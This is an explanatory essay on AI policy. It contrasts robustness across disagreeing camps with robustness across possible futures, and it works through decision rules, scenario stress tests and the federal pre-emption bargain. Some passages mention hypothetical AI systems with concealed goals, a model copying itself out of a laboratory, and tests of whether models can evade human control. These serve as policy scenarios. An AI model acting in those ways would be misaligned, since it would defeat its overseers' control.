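# Robustness across disagreeing stakeholders and robustness across possible worlds in AI policy

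## The camps, the goals and the futures in dispute

AI policy consists of the laws, standards and government programmes that shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. People who debate it disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, and whom it will hurt, but a few goals have support from nearly all of them. A goal can be called robust because opposing camps accept it or because it would work acceptably however AI turns out, and it can be robust in one of these senses without being robust in the other.

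Two widely read forecasts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described AI that takes over AI research and then improves very fast. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. Later that year, members of both teams published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all wanted transparency laws requiring frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, to disclose their safety measures. They also supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They wrote that many such actions are "sensible in any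 possible future world".

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders have spent heavily against AI regulation, also asks Congress for a national transparency standard in its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. So people who expect superintelligence within a decade or so, people who do not, and investors who want light rules all favour some form of disclosure.

Disclosure could have the same supporters whether it is a good idea under every forecast or just places little burden on each group and commits nobody to much. Their agreement may therefore show only that disclosure can pass, not that it is wise. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had disagreed over SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on safety duties for large models, had made both claims a year earlier. Their *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation,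 2024) recommended transparency as "lower-downside and more likely to gain widespread support" than other rules. The first claim concerns how a policy performs and the second concerns votes, and how far the second supports the first is an open question.

### Four camps

A camp here means a group of people in AI policy who broadly share expectations about AI and priorities for it. Four camps account for much of the American debate.

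Accelerationists expect AI to bring abundance, and to bring it sooner if government stays out of its builders' way. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics, Gage (2026) summarises their case that regulation entrenches the largest companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states' separate ones. They value growth and competition, especially from startups. Perault, writing for Andreessen Horowitz in *AI Model Facts*, argues that a large platform may have thousands of lawyers while a startup may not have a general counsel, so a broad disclosure mandate burdens the smaller firm most and leaves the market more concentrated. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made the same complaint in late 2026 about proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the compliance burden "fixed costs that big labs can absorb"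 (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The camp does support some laws. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap proposes prosecuting fraud and discrimination committed with AI, adding protections for children, and considering having a federal office test whether models can help with biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control.

AI ethics advocates expect the future to bring more of what AI is already doing. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, list surveillance and the miserable working conditions of data labourers among the harms this camp stresses. Its members care about the people harmed, often minorities and workers, and about who holds power over them. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in the institute's *Facing a Changing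 Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* that the push to put AI everywhere gives technology companies "new kinds of power". In policy, the camp fears weak rules that pass for strong ones. Brennan, Kak and West (2025) state in the subtitle of *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak regulation is as bad as none. When the Trump administration announced that it would test frontier models before release, the research institute Data & Society replied in *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) that government oversight was long overdue, but objected to relying on "a single point of intervention, in a lab environment".

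National-security hawks expect AI to decide which states hold military and economic power, and they see China close behind the United States. They want to protect the American lead and keep chips and trained models away from rivals. They consider a rule that slows only American companies worse than no rule. This camp's members are the hardest to identify because people in the other camps share its premise. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump, whose policy is otherwise accelerationist, said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins". Amodei, whom most observers would place among safety advocates, wrote in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Hawks disagree with many accelerationists about trade, because a hawk will give up the revenue from selling chips to China, while someone who mainly wants American firms to grow will be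 tempted to allow the sales.

Safety advocates expect AI to match and then exceed the best humans at nearly everything, and they think nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what people intend. They would accept large delays to avoid an irreversible disaster. Lifland, who clearly holds this view, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). If the deal fails, Lifland would resume as slowly as the United States can without losing. The camp fears measures that look adequate but are too small for the danger. Lifland thinks a purely domestic slowdown is one such measure, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

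These camps are simplifications, and some of the sharpest disagreements are within them. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in the same essay that Lifland answers. In an earlier edition of the guide, Gage writes that some safety advocates see Anthropic as a hypocrite and others see it as the best hope, and that technology investors on the right are in "open war" with Trump's base over whether federal law should override state law. Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit neatly into any of the four camps. They doubt the safety advocates' forecasts, and Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, groups them as "skeptics" who worry more about bias, fraud and corporate concentration, which puts them close to the ethics camp.

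Gage instead divides the field into six factions, the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. This division includes two populist groups but no separate faction for national-security hawks. The left-wing populists care less about what AI is than about who controls it. Gage's division is probably better for predicting votes. In November 2026, local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which a list of accelerationists, ethicists, hawks and safety advocates would not lead anyone to expect. The fourfold division is more useful for thinking about futures, because including the hawks brings in a possible world, the US-China race, that would otherwise be overlooked.

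### What they disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how fast AI will improve. In the Asterisk essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do whatever top humans can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that humans would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Those are very different worlds to make laws for. But when some of the eventual co-authors spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, they were surprised to find none.

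*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the feud between the ethics and safety camps, argues that they differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AI will escape control. Safety advocates think it will eventually be possible to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics advocates think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much follows from this estimate, including how urgent the matter is and how much regulation is proportionate.

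Which country leads in AI is also a factual question. If the United States were ten years ahead of China, Lifland's case that an international deal is needed would be much weaker. People can also be forecasting different things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) points out that some people use "artificial intelligence" for systems that will soon do all human cognitive work, while others mean very good versions of today's language models.

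Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same forecast. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, argues for more tolerance of risk and more weight on growth, and says that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should bear "even large existential risks". Suppose Rinehart and a safety advocate both put the chance of catastrophe from fast development at 2 percent, and both expect it to save a hundred million lives through earlier cures. They could still vote opposite ways because they disagree about whether saving those lives justifies the risk to humanity's future.

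The camps also differ over whose harm counts. Ethics advocates accuse safety advocates of caring about a harm only when it threatens the majority, even though the damage from algorithms tends to fall on minorities. The 2023 essay reports the safety camp's reply that fixing present harms alone could amount to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. That reply depends on a factual claim that catastrophe is coming. So a dispute that both sides conduct as a moral one may rest largely on different estimates of how likely catastrophe is, though it is often hard to tell from the outside how much. The distinction matters for policy because evidence can narrow a gap in forecasts but does much less to change how someone weighs a cure today against a catastrophe later.

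### The policies used as examples

Transparency duties legally require AI developers to publish information or report it to government. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* asks for a framework for developing models safely and a "system card" for each model, which typically describes how the company built and tested it. The a16z version covers basic facts such as who built the model, when it came out and which languages it supports, so the camps do not all endorse the same duty.

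Government evaluation capacity is the staff, methods and access needed to test AI systems without taking the developer's word for the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does most of this testing. Capacity is separate from authority. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Ball calls the federal government's review of frontier models, which no statute authorizes, "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

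Chip export controls ban or require a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, chiefly China. They are meant to limit the computing power a rival can use to train and run AI.

People pursue an intermediate goal because it makes later goals easier to reach. Transparency can be an intermediate goal. Anthropic argues that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted.

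### The camps in December 2026

Accelerationists still have influence in the White House, but they did badly in the November midterm elections. The campaign network funded by Andreessen Horowitz's founders and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna lost all three of the competitive general-election races it picked, according to Gage. The Democrats backed by the safety camp's main network won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Anthropic gave $40 million to that network's nonprofit arm. The ethics camp spent nothing on candidates. These results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy, since Democrats flipped more than forty House seats and the effect of the money is hard to separate from that national swing. The results do change who writes the bills. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and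 adds that Amodei and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year over China and open-source models.

The heads of the leading laboratories have called for limits on their own race, and reactions have not followed the old divisions. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and startups can't. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's September proposals as too weak, because bank regulators rely on the threat of government penalties and the independent monitoring Amodei describes has no such backing. Some free-market writers would accept a federal law under certain conditions. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks a national framework could help consumers and industry provided it overrides state rules.

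The proposals in Congress range from a ban on superintelligence, with up to twenty years in prison for violators, to a plan by Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. The Thune-Klobuchar plan is close to what *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* jointly endorsed. Basu thought in September that political pressure might allow narrow bipartisan measures of this kind, though any meaningful regulation would still have to survive Trump's veto. At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws since the laboratory heads began asking for them.

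## What makes a policy goal robust across possible worlds

A policy goal is scenario-robust if it performs acceptably, by a stated measure, in every possible world that nobody can rule out. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams claimed this kind of robustness for disclosure and similar measures when they wrote that those measures made sense in any future. To check such a claim, someone has to list the worlds, choose a measure of performance, work out what would happen in each world if government did nothing, and choose a rule for combining the results into one verdict.

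Doing nothing is hard to define as a baseline because existing oversight would continue. If Congress passed no disclosure law, state laws and the informal federal review of frontier models would remain, so an assessment of a federal law should count only what it adds and, if it overrides state laws, what it removes. The goal also has to be specific enough to score. "Transparency" is too vague, but analysts can at least try to score a duty to publish a system card before each release.

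### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The standard way to choose between options is to multiply how well each option does in each world by that world's probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. This works if the probabilities are reliable. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank paper mostly about climate and infrastructure, discusses what to do when they are not. It uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces work, how likely the various outcomes are, or how much each outcome is worth. Past data are enough to calculate the chance of a car crash, but not the chances of different rates of global growth over several decades. Experts tend to be overconfident even about the next year. American forecasters gave ranges that they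 thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the following year's change in GDP, but between 1993 and 2010 the actual figure fell outside the range in 6 of 18 years.

AI policy involves all these kinds of disagreement. The camps differ over dates and values, and people also dispute whether AI that does AI research would keep speeding up its own progress. Averaging the camps' probabilities would not help much, because it would produce a forecast that no camp believes.

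Kalra and colleagues suggest looking instead for an option that does well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. They compare a crop that gives a steady yield in drought or heavy rain with one that gives more in normal weather but fails otherwise. A farmer with savings or insurance can sensibly plant the second crop, but a farmer whom a few bad years would ruin should plant the first. Choosing the robust option means giving up some of the gains possible in normal conditions, which is worthwhile mainly when mistakes are hard to recover from. The camps disagree about whether a mistake about AI would be recoverable.

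### The rules and a worked example

Suppose a government is choosing between three AI policies, P, Q and R, and has scored each from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) in three worlds.

| Option | Slow progress | Race | Takeoff | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| R | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Doing nothing | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The most demanding rule requires a policy to be no worse than doing nothing in any world, and better in at least one. P and R pass, but Q fails because it scores 4 in the slow world, where doing nothing scores 5. The same rule can compare policies with each other, but it gives no winner here because each of the three beats each of the others in at least one world. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), which compares eleven ways to calculate robustness, points out that when one option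 beats another in every world, their ranking is the same whichever calculation is used. The ranking can depend on the calculation when different options do better in different worlds, as they do here.

The best-worst-case rule, or maximin, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It selects the option whose lowest score is highest. If *f*(*x*, *s*) is the score of option *x* in world *s*, the rule selects the *x* that maximizes the minimum of *f*(*x*, *s*) over all worlds *s*. P and R can both score as low as 1, while Q never scores below 3, so the rule selects Q.

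Leonard Savage's 1951 rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a world is how far it scores below the best option for that world. In symbols, the regret of *x* in *s* is max *f*(*y*, *s*) − *f*(*x*, *s*), where *y* ranges over all the options. The best scores are 9 in the slow world, 5 in the race and 3 in the takeoff, so P has regrets of 0, 3 and 2, Q has 5, 1 and 0, and R has 2, 0 and 2. The rule picks R, whose largest regret is 2, compared with 3 for P and 5 for Q. It ranks Q below doing nothing, whose largest regret is 4. A supporter of Q and someone who wants no policy could therefore each cite a textbook robustness rule against the other, using the same scores.

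Regret also depends, awkwardly, on which other options are available. If we add a policy S that is useless except in a takeoff and scores 0, 0 and 9, its largest regret is 9, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But S raises the best available score in the takeoff world from 3 to 9, which increases the largest regret to 8 for P and R but only to 6 for Q. The choice moves from R to Q although neither policy's scores have changed, so whoever draws up the list of options has some influence over which policy is chosen.

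The last rule counts the worlds in which an option is good enough. It builds on Herbert Simon's observation that people often look for something that meets their requirements rather than the best possible result. The winner depends on the threshold for "good enough". If the threshold is 3, Q wins because it passes in all three worlds. At 5, R wins by passing in two. At 8, P wins because no other option reaches 8 in any world. A high threshold favours the riskiest option in this table, although McPhail and colleagues associate high thresholds with strong aversion to risk.

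Calling an option robust therefore means little without naming the rule. Scenario robustness requires acceptable performance in every world, so only Q could qualify, and only if the government accepts a score of 3.

The same problem arises in studies of real policy decisions. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five robustness measures on Europe's transition to sustainable energy, finds that they emphasise different aspects of robustness, and recommends using more than one. McPhail and colleagues offer guidance on choosing a measure. A threshold suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water. Regret suits a planner who worries about paying for reservoirs that nobody turns out to need. Rules based on the worst cases suit decisions where failure would be severe. This advice is sensible, but it will not settle an argument about AI, because both sides can follow it correctly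 and choose different measures. A safety advocate will think failure could be severe and look at the worst case, while an accelerationist will worry about lost growth and look at regret.

### Robust Decision Making and the California water plan

Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation and others developed Robust Decision Making, a procedure for long-lived decisions under deep uncertainty. As Kalra and colleagues describe it, stakeholders and analysts first agree on the goals, the uncertainties and the options. They do not have to agree on which future is likely. The analysts then use computer models to test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and search the resulting database for the conditions under which each option fails. If the search suggests a new or amended option, as it often does, the process starts again. Otherwise, the participants weigh the trade-offs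 between the options. They repeat the whole process until the decision makers settle on one.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, used the method on its long-term plan. It wanted reliable water at low cost but did not know what climate to plan for. Twenty-one climate models projected warming of 0.1 to 2.1 degrees Celsius and changes in winter rain and snow ranging from a 19 percent decrease to an 8 percent increase. The analysts tested the existing plan in 200 simulated futures, varying the climate, social and economic conditions, costs, and how well the agency carried out the plan. The plan's cost was unacceptably high in 120 of them.

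The analysis also showed that the plan did badly when the climate was drier, when the agency could get less imported water, and when less water seeped into the ground. The agency came up with eight possible additions. All the augmented plans cost less and were less vulnerable, but some would have been harder to carry out than others, so the managers used charts to compare robustness with difficulty. They chose to make the plan flexible and to expand water recycling and surplus water storage in the near term. The number of futures with unacceptable costs fell from 120 to 25. Kalra and colleagues add that the exercise won over ratepayers who doubted climate change.

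Nobody had said how likely each of the 200 futures was, so the first result does not mean that the old plan had a 60 percent chance of failing. The revised plan still failed in 25 of them, so it was robust only in the sense of being good enough in most worlds. Sometimes even that is hard to achieve. When a US-Canadian board used a similar method to choose rules for the water flowing out of Lake Superior, its two best plans still failed under some quite plausible climates, and the board recommended pairing the rules with a programme for adjusting them later.

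Being able to adjust is one of several features that tend to make a decision robust. Another is being worthwhile in almost any climate, as repairing leaky pipes is. A safety margin also helps. Copenhagen designs its drains for 70 percent more runoff than it has now, because extra capacity is cheap to include at the start and expensive to add later. Decisions that are easy to reverse tend to be robust too. A government can lift a ban on building on a possible flood plain if the area proves safe, but it cannot easily move a town that it has allowed to grow there.

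It is hard to say whether restricting chip exports or allowing them keeps more options open. The United States can later sell chips it withholds today, but it cannot recall chips it has already sold. However, export controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and lifting them would not undo that. The answer probably depends on how soon AI becomes decisive.

### Stress tests for AI policy

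The California analysts could count failures because they had a model that estimated what a plan would cost under a given set of assumptions. The model drew on climate physics and decades of experience with pipes and rainfall. In AI policy, nobody has a tested model of how a disclosure law changes what a laboratory does, or of how the Chinese government responds to export controls.

The 2026 post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes building software that generates tens of thousands of futures against which think tanks could test their plans. Its author knew of nobody doing this kind of computational modelling for AI governance. The case for generating so many futures is fairly convincing, because a few uncertain questions produce more combinations than a workshop can discuss. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to stop chips getting out or to stop materials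 getting in, or it might invade. The chip factories might survive, their owner might destroy them, or the staff might stay at home. The US might or might not have stockpiled chips.

The post gives the project five stars out of five for tractability because the method is tried and tested elsewhere, which seems too optimistic. It explains the method with the board game Othello, in which a computer can play a strategy billions of times and count how often it wins. But Othello has known rules and an agreed way to tell who won. In AI policy, it is easy to generate futures but very hard to say how well a policy does in each one. If the programmer guesses that audits halve the number of accidents, running the model ten thousand times does not make that guess more accurate. The author also concedes that think tanks sharing one model might all make the same mistake. Building several rival models would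 help with that, and *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes such pluralism central to the approach.

For now, people test AI policies by judgment. The main official tool is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures without giving their likelihoods. In the mildest, Slow Burn, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In the most extreme, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, the United States and China are in an arms race, and AI systems have concealed goals. Each scenario assumes that the British government does nothing, so that departments can add a policy and ask what would change. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five more scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

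Officials and experts then usually meet to discuss how a policy would fare in each future. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) tries to make this more systematic by checking where a university's published rules break down as AI goes from assisting with an activity, to doing delegated parts of it, to replacing the person. Another researcher could repeat the procedure, which is an advantage over a workshop. But it tests only the written rules, and rules that pass may still fail in practice if nobody follows them.

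*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, asks advocates to write a plausible, concrete story in which their proposal makes the world better. The exercise can show that a proposal has no content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI, for example, may have no idea what it would involve. It can also show that a proposal misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a company must decide whether to keep using a system it does not trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the group thinks a liability law would make little difference at that point. The group also changed its own plan for the United States and China to agree to a pause. While writing, it realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

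This is a much weaker test than robustness, because a proposal passes if it works in one plausible world. The group acknowledges that a good story is not enough and warns that people who have written a scenario in detail tend to overestimate how likely it is. Its remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes testing responses to disasters as well as attempts to prevent them. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself further. AI laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies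 might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. Mengesha presents this as an application of robustness thinking. It would reveal contradictions that nobody can see today, but it would not measure how much harm a given set of plans prevents.

### Where the test can mislead

A policy that works in every scenario it is tested against can still fail if the real future is not among them. The Government Office for Science made its first set of scenarios in 2023 by taking five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. So the people testing policies never saw eight futures that the office considered coherent. Three years later, the office rewrote every scenario. It merged one into another, added one in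 which AI mostly helps workers rather than replacing them, and cut the safety score of its most extreme future from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale. In the new set, more capable AI is generally more widely used. The office admits that this assumption could be wrong, and anyone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did would want to prioritize a scenario with very capable AI and little adoption.

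The result can depend on which worlds are on the list. If the government in the example could rule out a takeoff, R would beat Q in both remaining worlds and there would be no reason to consider Q. Safety advocates and ethics advocates dispute whether a takeoff belongs on the list. Adding more worlds as a precaution does not always help. If the list includes a catastrophe in which every policy scores 0, all the policies tie under the best-worst-case rule.

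A goal can also look robust because it does very little. A law that only required developers to state who built a model and when it came out would score about the same as doing nothing in all three worlds. It could easily pass the "no worse in any world" test, which Q fails even though Q is the only policy that does much good in a takeoff. Regret shows this problem better, because the law would fall about 4 points short of P in the slow world and 3 short of R in a race. If someone calls a modest measure robust, it helps to ask in which world it makes a noticeable difference, and how much.

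Whether a policy goal is robust also depends on how its results are measured. Kalra and colleagues cite estimates of the benefits of protecting New Orleans from hurricanes that run from $0.6 billion to $140 billion. Part of that range comes from the science, such as how climate change affects hurricanes, and part comes from ethical views about risk and inequality. Scoring an AI policy from 0 to 10 involves the same kind of choice, though the score doesn't show it. In one of the British scenarios, Transformation Economy, productivity rises dramatically, AI displaces a large share of office workers, and much of the profit goes abroad. A policy that speeds up adoption would do well in that world on output per worker but badly on the number of people in work.

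Kalra and colleagues recommend keeping the measures separate, for example by counting lives saved without putting a price on them. Similarly, in the Lake Superior study, shippers, boaters, power companies and environmental groups each defined the water levels they could not accept. Keeping measures separate makes the value judgments visible and sometimes shows how a second policy could make up for harm done by the first. But it also makes robustness harder to achieve, because a policy now has to do acceptably in every world on every measure. If no policy does, someone still has to decide whose measure to compromise on.

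## What makes a policy goal acceptable to opposing camps

A goal has cross-camp acceptability if every major camp, given its own beliefs and values, supports it or at least does not block it. No stress test can establish this, because it depends on what people want and will tolerate. Camps can come to support the same goal in four ways, and each gives different information about the goal.

### Four kinds of consensus

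Sometimes opposing camps want the same thing for the same reasons. Nobody in AI policy wants a chatbot to help an amateur make a pandemic virus, and a safety advocate and a venture capitalist would explain why in much the same way. Agreement like this shows that the camps share the value and the assumptions behind the goal, but those assumptions could still be wrong.

The camps can also want the same thing for different reasons. A hawk may support chip export controls to preserve the American lead, while a safety advocate may support them because a bigger lead leaves more time for caution. Each camp thinks the goal does some good in the future it expects. But each camp's support lasts only as long as its reason does. If China offered a treaty to slow AI down, the safety advocate might trade the controls away and the hawk might not. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin objected that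 such unanimity can be spurious when the reasons contradict each other.

A camp tolerates a goal when it dislikes the goal, or doesn't care about it, but doesn't think it is worth opposing. A camp that tolerates a goal probably expects only limited harm from it, but toleration is evidence of almost nothing about benefits. Toleration is also easy to confuse with weakness, because a camp without votes or money may stay quiet about a law it detests. The ethics camp, which spent nothing on candidates in the 2026 midterms, is probably the easiest to misread in this way.

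In a package deal, each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants more. Suppose three camps rate two measures against the present situation, using positive numbers for improvements and negative numbers for losses.

| Measure | Safety advocates | Accelerationists | Ethics advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| National safety rules | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| Overriding most state AI laws | −3 | +6 | −4 |
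| Both together | +2 | +4 | −3 |

Accelerationists would block the safety rules if proposed alone, and safety advocates would block the override if proposed alone, but both camps gain from the pair. Their support for the pair is therefore very little evidence of what they think of either half. In this example, the accelerationists still think the safety rules are a bad idea, and they have a strong reason to weaken them later if they can keep the override. The ethics advocates are worse off because the bargain gives up laws they valued. A deal between two opposing camps can look like a broad consensus without being acceptable to every camp.

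### Sunstein and Rawls

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" in the 1990s, mainly to explain how judges decide cases together. Judges on the same court may hold incompatible theories of what free speech is for and still agree that a particular speaker should win. They agree on the result, and often on a modest rule that explains it, without settling the theory behind it. Citizens do the same. Some people want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, others to keep ecosystems stable, and others because a rare plant might yield a medicine, and they can all support the same law. Sunstein thought the practice saves time and also limits what the losing side gives up, since people who lose a narrow decision lose only that decision and nobody officially tells them that their deepest convictions are false.

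The philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society can be stable when its citizens hold religious and moral doctrines that they will never reconcile. His answer was an "overlapping consensus" on basic principles of justice. Each group keeps its own doctrine and finds moral reasons within it to support the shared principles.

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps because it would lose too much by breaking it. The standard example is religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so each side tolerated the other only while it lacked the power to win. In an overlapping consensus, a group that came to power would keep respecting the shared principles because it believed in them.

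Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements usually concern particular decisions, and the parties may accept them for any reason, including convenience. Rawls's overlapping consensus concerns the general principles behind a society's main institutions, and each party must endorse them for moral reasons of its own. If one side became strong enough to get its way without the other, an overlapping consensus should survive, a truce probably wouldn't, and an incompletely theorized agreement might or might not, since the term leaves open how deeply anyone is committed.

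Most agreements in AI policy are much closer to Sunstein's kind. Two people can support the same incident-reporting rule without sharing any view of what governments owe their citizens. For a Rawlsian agreement, libertarian investors and their critics would both have to accept, as a matter of justice, a principle such as that companies must answer to the public for the risks they impose. The two groups might not mean the same thing by it.

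### Near-term and long-term concerns

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy. They wrote about a split between researchers who worked on present harms such as bias and surveillance (roughly the ethics camp) and those who worked on the risks of much more capable systems (roughly the safety camp). They thought that people exaggerated the split and that it was reducing both groups' influence, since policymakers who watch experts quarrel start to treat them as interest groups.

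Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that quarrelling does harm. In 2003, a public feud between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over what nanotechnology could do reduced the field to a caricature. Stix and Maas think it also wasted a chance to get politicians to take the responsible development of nanotechnology seriously. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete policy goals, won over officials at home and built links with Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit these scientists with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. The cases are suggestive but few, and the two superpowers had other reasons to sign the treaty, including the expense of their arsenals.

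Stix and Maas set two conditions for setting theory aside. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody is likely to resolve it soon or because there is too little time to argue it through, and there must be an urgent practical problem that both sides share. They then suggest four areas where the two groups could work together:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse, which one group wants because of fraud and abuse of vulnerable people and the other because of the open development of advanced AI
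- international rules on military AI, where the two groups already had years of shared effort behind them
- protection of public debate against AI-made disinformation
- limits on tools that let companies or governments steer what people see and believe, which one group fears as surveillance and the other as a way for one generation to fix its values in place for good

They add that rules written for such a coalition should last longer, because the rules wouldn't assume that AI will advance and wouldn't become obsolete if it does.

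Whether the two conditions hold depends on beliefs that the camps dispute. Stix and Maas admit this about urgency, since someone who thinks AI problems can wait has no reason to set the argument aside. The same is true of intractability. Members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams did not strongly disagree about the near term, which suggests that at least part of their dispute was easier to resolve than it appeared.

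Stix and Maas concede serious limits to agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. The parties haven't settled when the agreement should stop applying, so it is a stopgap that may break down without warning when AI changes. It can also end debate too early, leaving both groups with one policy when another year of argument would have led them both to prefer a different one. If the drafting is sloppy, the groups may agree only on vague wording such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the parties have stopped discussing their differences and still have no policy. They recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

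The 2021 proposal has a larger limit, which there was less reason to consider at the time. It joins two camps that both want more oversight of AI, but leaves out accelerationists and hawks, who have had more influence over recent American policy and would often prefer that those two camps stay divided. Reaching agreement with such opponents usually requires offering them something in return.

### The pre-emption bargain

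Accelerationists want Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means overriding them with national standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI. The attempt offered opponents little in return. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

A few months later, a "grand bargain" dominated many of the backroom conversations at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, according to Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future*. Safety advocates would get federal regulation of frontier models, and accelerationists would get a broad override of the state laws they detest. Almost everyone Leicht met there would have enacted the deal if they could. This is weaker evidence of broad support than it seems, because Leicht favours the deal and the attendees had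 chosen to spend three days talking to their opponents.

Leicht argues that both groups were losing influence to a wider public that distrusts technology, so they should agree to the bargain and establish a framework "while they still can". Because this argument rests on power, the bargain is a truce in Rawls's terms. As is usual in a truce, each side suspected the other of planning to cheat, and many of them had fought over SB 1047 the year before. Within weeks, a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence had confirmed many observers' worst fears about the safety movement. Hostile posts about Anthropic and SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, had made others doubt that accelerationists would compromise.

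The bargain reached Congress anyway. In March 2026, the White House published its own framework, which would have overridden state laws on developer liability and avoided creating a new regulator. The technology industry praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which was much closer to what people had discussed in Berkeley. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, set up licensed outside auditors, and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 attempt, accepted real federal duties,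 while Trahan accepted broad pre-emption despite having favoured more oversight.

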